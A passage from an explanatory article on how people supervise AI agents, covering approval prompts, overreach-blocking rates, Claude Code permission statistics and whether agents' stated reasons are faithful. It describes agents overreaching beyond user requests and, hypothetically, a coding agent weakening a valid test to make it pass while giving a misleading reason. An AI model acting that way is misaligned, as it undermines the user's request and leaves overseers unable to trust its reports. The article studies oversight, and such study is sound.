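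The share of overreaching actions blocked is a fairer comparison because it counts every such action, whether or not it triggered a prompt. But it still compares three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature. People who wrote rules made some decisions before they knew what the agent would propose, and they saw fewer prompts than people who had to review every action. Either difference could have affected the result.

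People were also not assigned to groups fully at random. Nineteen of the 35 people in the third condition joined after Yan extended recruitment for that condition only. The results were similar without these 19, although this left just 16 people who had written rules.

Overreach isn't always harmful or unwanted, either. Most people in every condition approved one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But some approvals conflicted with what participants had said before the simulated day, when they were asked how an agent should handle such actions. Participants who had answered "never" later saw a prompt for the action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24 of them.

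The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so people could see what the agent was about to do. Many explanations are meant to help people predict this. People also had to compare the action with their original request and be willing to refuse it.

### How people approve and interrupt agents in real use

Coding agents ask for permission much more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans they review.

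The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe and useful, a careful person would approve 97% of them. Users may also reject a plan only to refine it before work starts. To find out how well people review commands, researchers have to know which ones are dangerous.

Anthropic therefore had an outside company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent on code that wasn't theirs. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

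Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default for many users. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, they missed so many obvious dangers that permission requests are probably weak protection by themselves, especially late in a long session.

In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for overreach. The testers did much worse, but they had to spot one dangerous, technical command among many routine ones. Either the rarity of the dangerous command or its technical nature could explain the gap.

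Experienced users of Claude Code appear to rely less on approving individual actions. Blockchain News, reporting on Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, gives these figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | about 20% | over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

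Experienced users may have learned when the agent needs help, so they let it work and step in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly interprets the pattern as a change in how people oversee the agent, not an end to oversight. But people who keep using the agent for 750 sessions may have been different from other users from the start. An agent that doesn't stop for permission may also do more in each turn, so users have more to interrupt.

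The default settings may also explain part of the increase in automatic approval. Anthropic's text, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that users had to approve each action manually unless they changed the settings, so some may have discovered only later an option they would have preferred from the start. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions were well timed.

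Developers disagree about how closely they should watch an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee felt that following the agent too closely turned a person from a user into a maintainer of AI. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

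### When a written reason helps predict the next action

A written reason can help a supervisor predict an agent's actions only if it reflects what determines them. Researchers call such a reason *faithful*. Suppose a coding agent edits a failing test and writes that the test was out of date. If that is why it made the edit, it should leave up-to-date tests alone. But if the agent makes whatever edit gets a test to pass soonest, it may also weaken a valid test that fails because of a real bug, which a supervisor who believed the stated reason would not expect.

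People can check an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstance it mentions and running the task again. For example, an agent might say it edited a test because the test was out of date. If it still edits the test when the test is clearly up to date, and gives another reason, the first reason probably did not determine the action.

A faithful reason can be useful even when it is mistaken. For example, an agent might look up the full aquarium price because it assumes that a family lives outside the state. If the agent states that assumption, the supervisor can correct it. An unfaithful reason may hide the assumption from the supervisor.

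Suppose the supervisor in the first section's example, where the team scores 800 points if nobody intervenes, takes over whenever the agent's reasoning looks doubtful:

| How often the reasoning looks doubtful | In the 20 bad situations | In the 80 good situations | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects what goes wrong | 70% | 10% | 880 |
| It is unrelated to what goes wrong | 30% | 30% | 752 |
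| It always looks plausible | 0% | 0% | 800 |

She does worse when she follows the unrelated reasoning than when she ignores it. If the reasoning always looks plausible, she never intervenes, which is similar to how people can rely too much on advice that comes with an explanation.

There is already evidence that supervisors shouldn't assume an agent's account is accurate or complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several papers to warn that explanations from generative AI may not match the process that produced its output. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a model may not display all of its reasoning, and that the displayed reasoning helps only if people can keep up with it.

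Plans are also an imperfect guide to what an agent will do. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent failed about a third of the time even with a perfect plan. In roughly half of those failures it chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action. Like the cooking agent's broken announcements, the plan may have been a sincere statement of what the agent would do, but the agent didn't always carry it out.

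The 12 people interviewed for VibeTrace, most of them software engineers, preferred records of an agent's observable actions to the agent's own summaries. Software that runs the agent can record each command, changed file and test result without relying on the agent's account. Such a record would have shown two items in the pizza order instead of three. But it can't show why the agent acted, so a supervisor would still have to infer what the agent might do in a new situation.

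None of these experiments varied whether the agent's reasons were faithful. Researchers could do so by giving one group of supervisors reasons that had passed the test of changed circumstances and another group equally fluent reasons that had failed it, much as the cooking-game experiment compared real arrows with random ones. If both groups intervened equally well, the faithfulness of the reasons would not be helping the supervisors.
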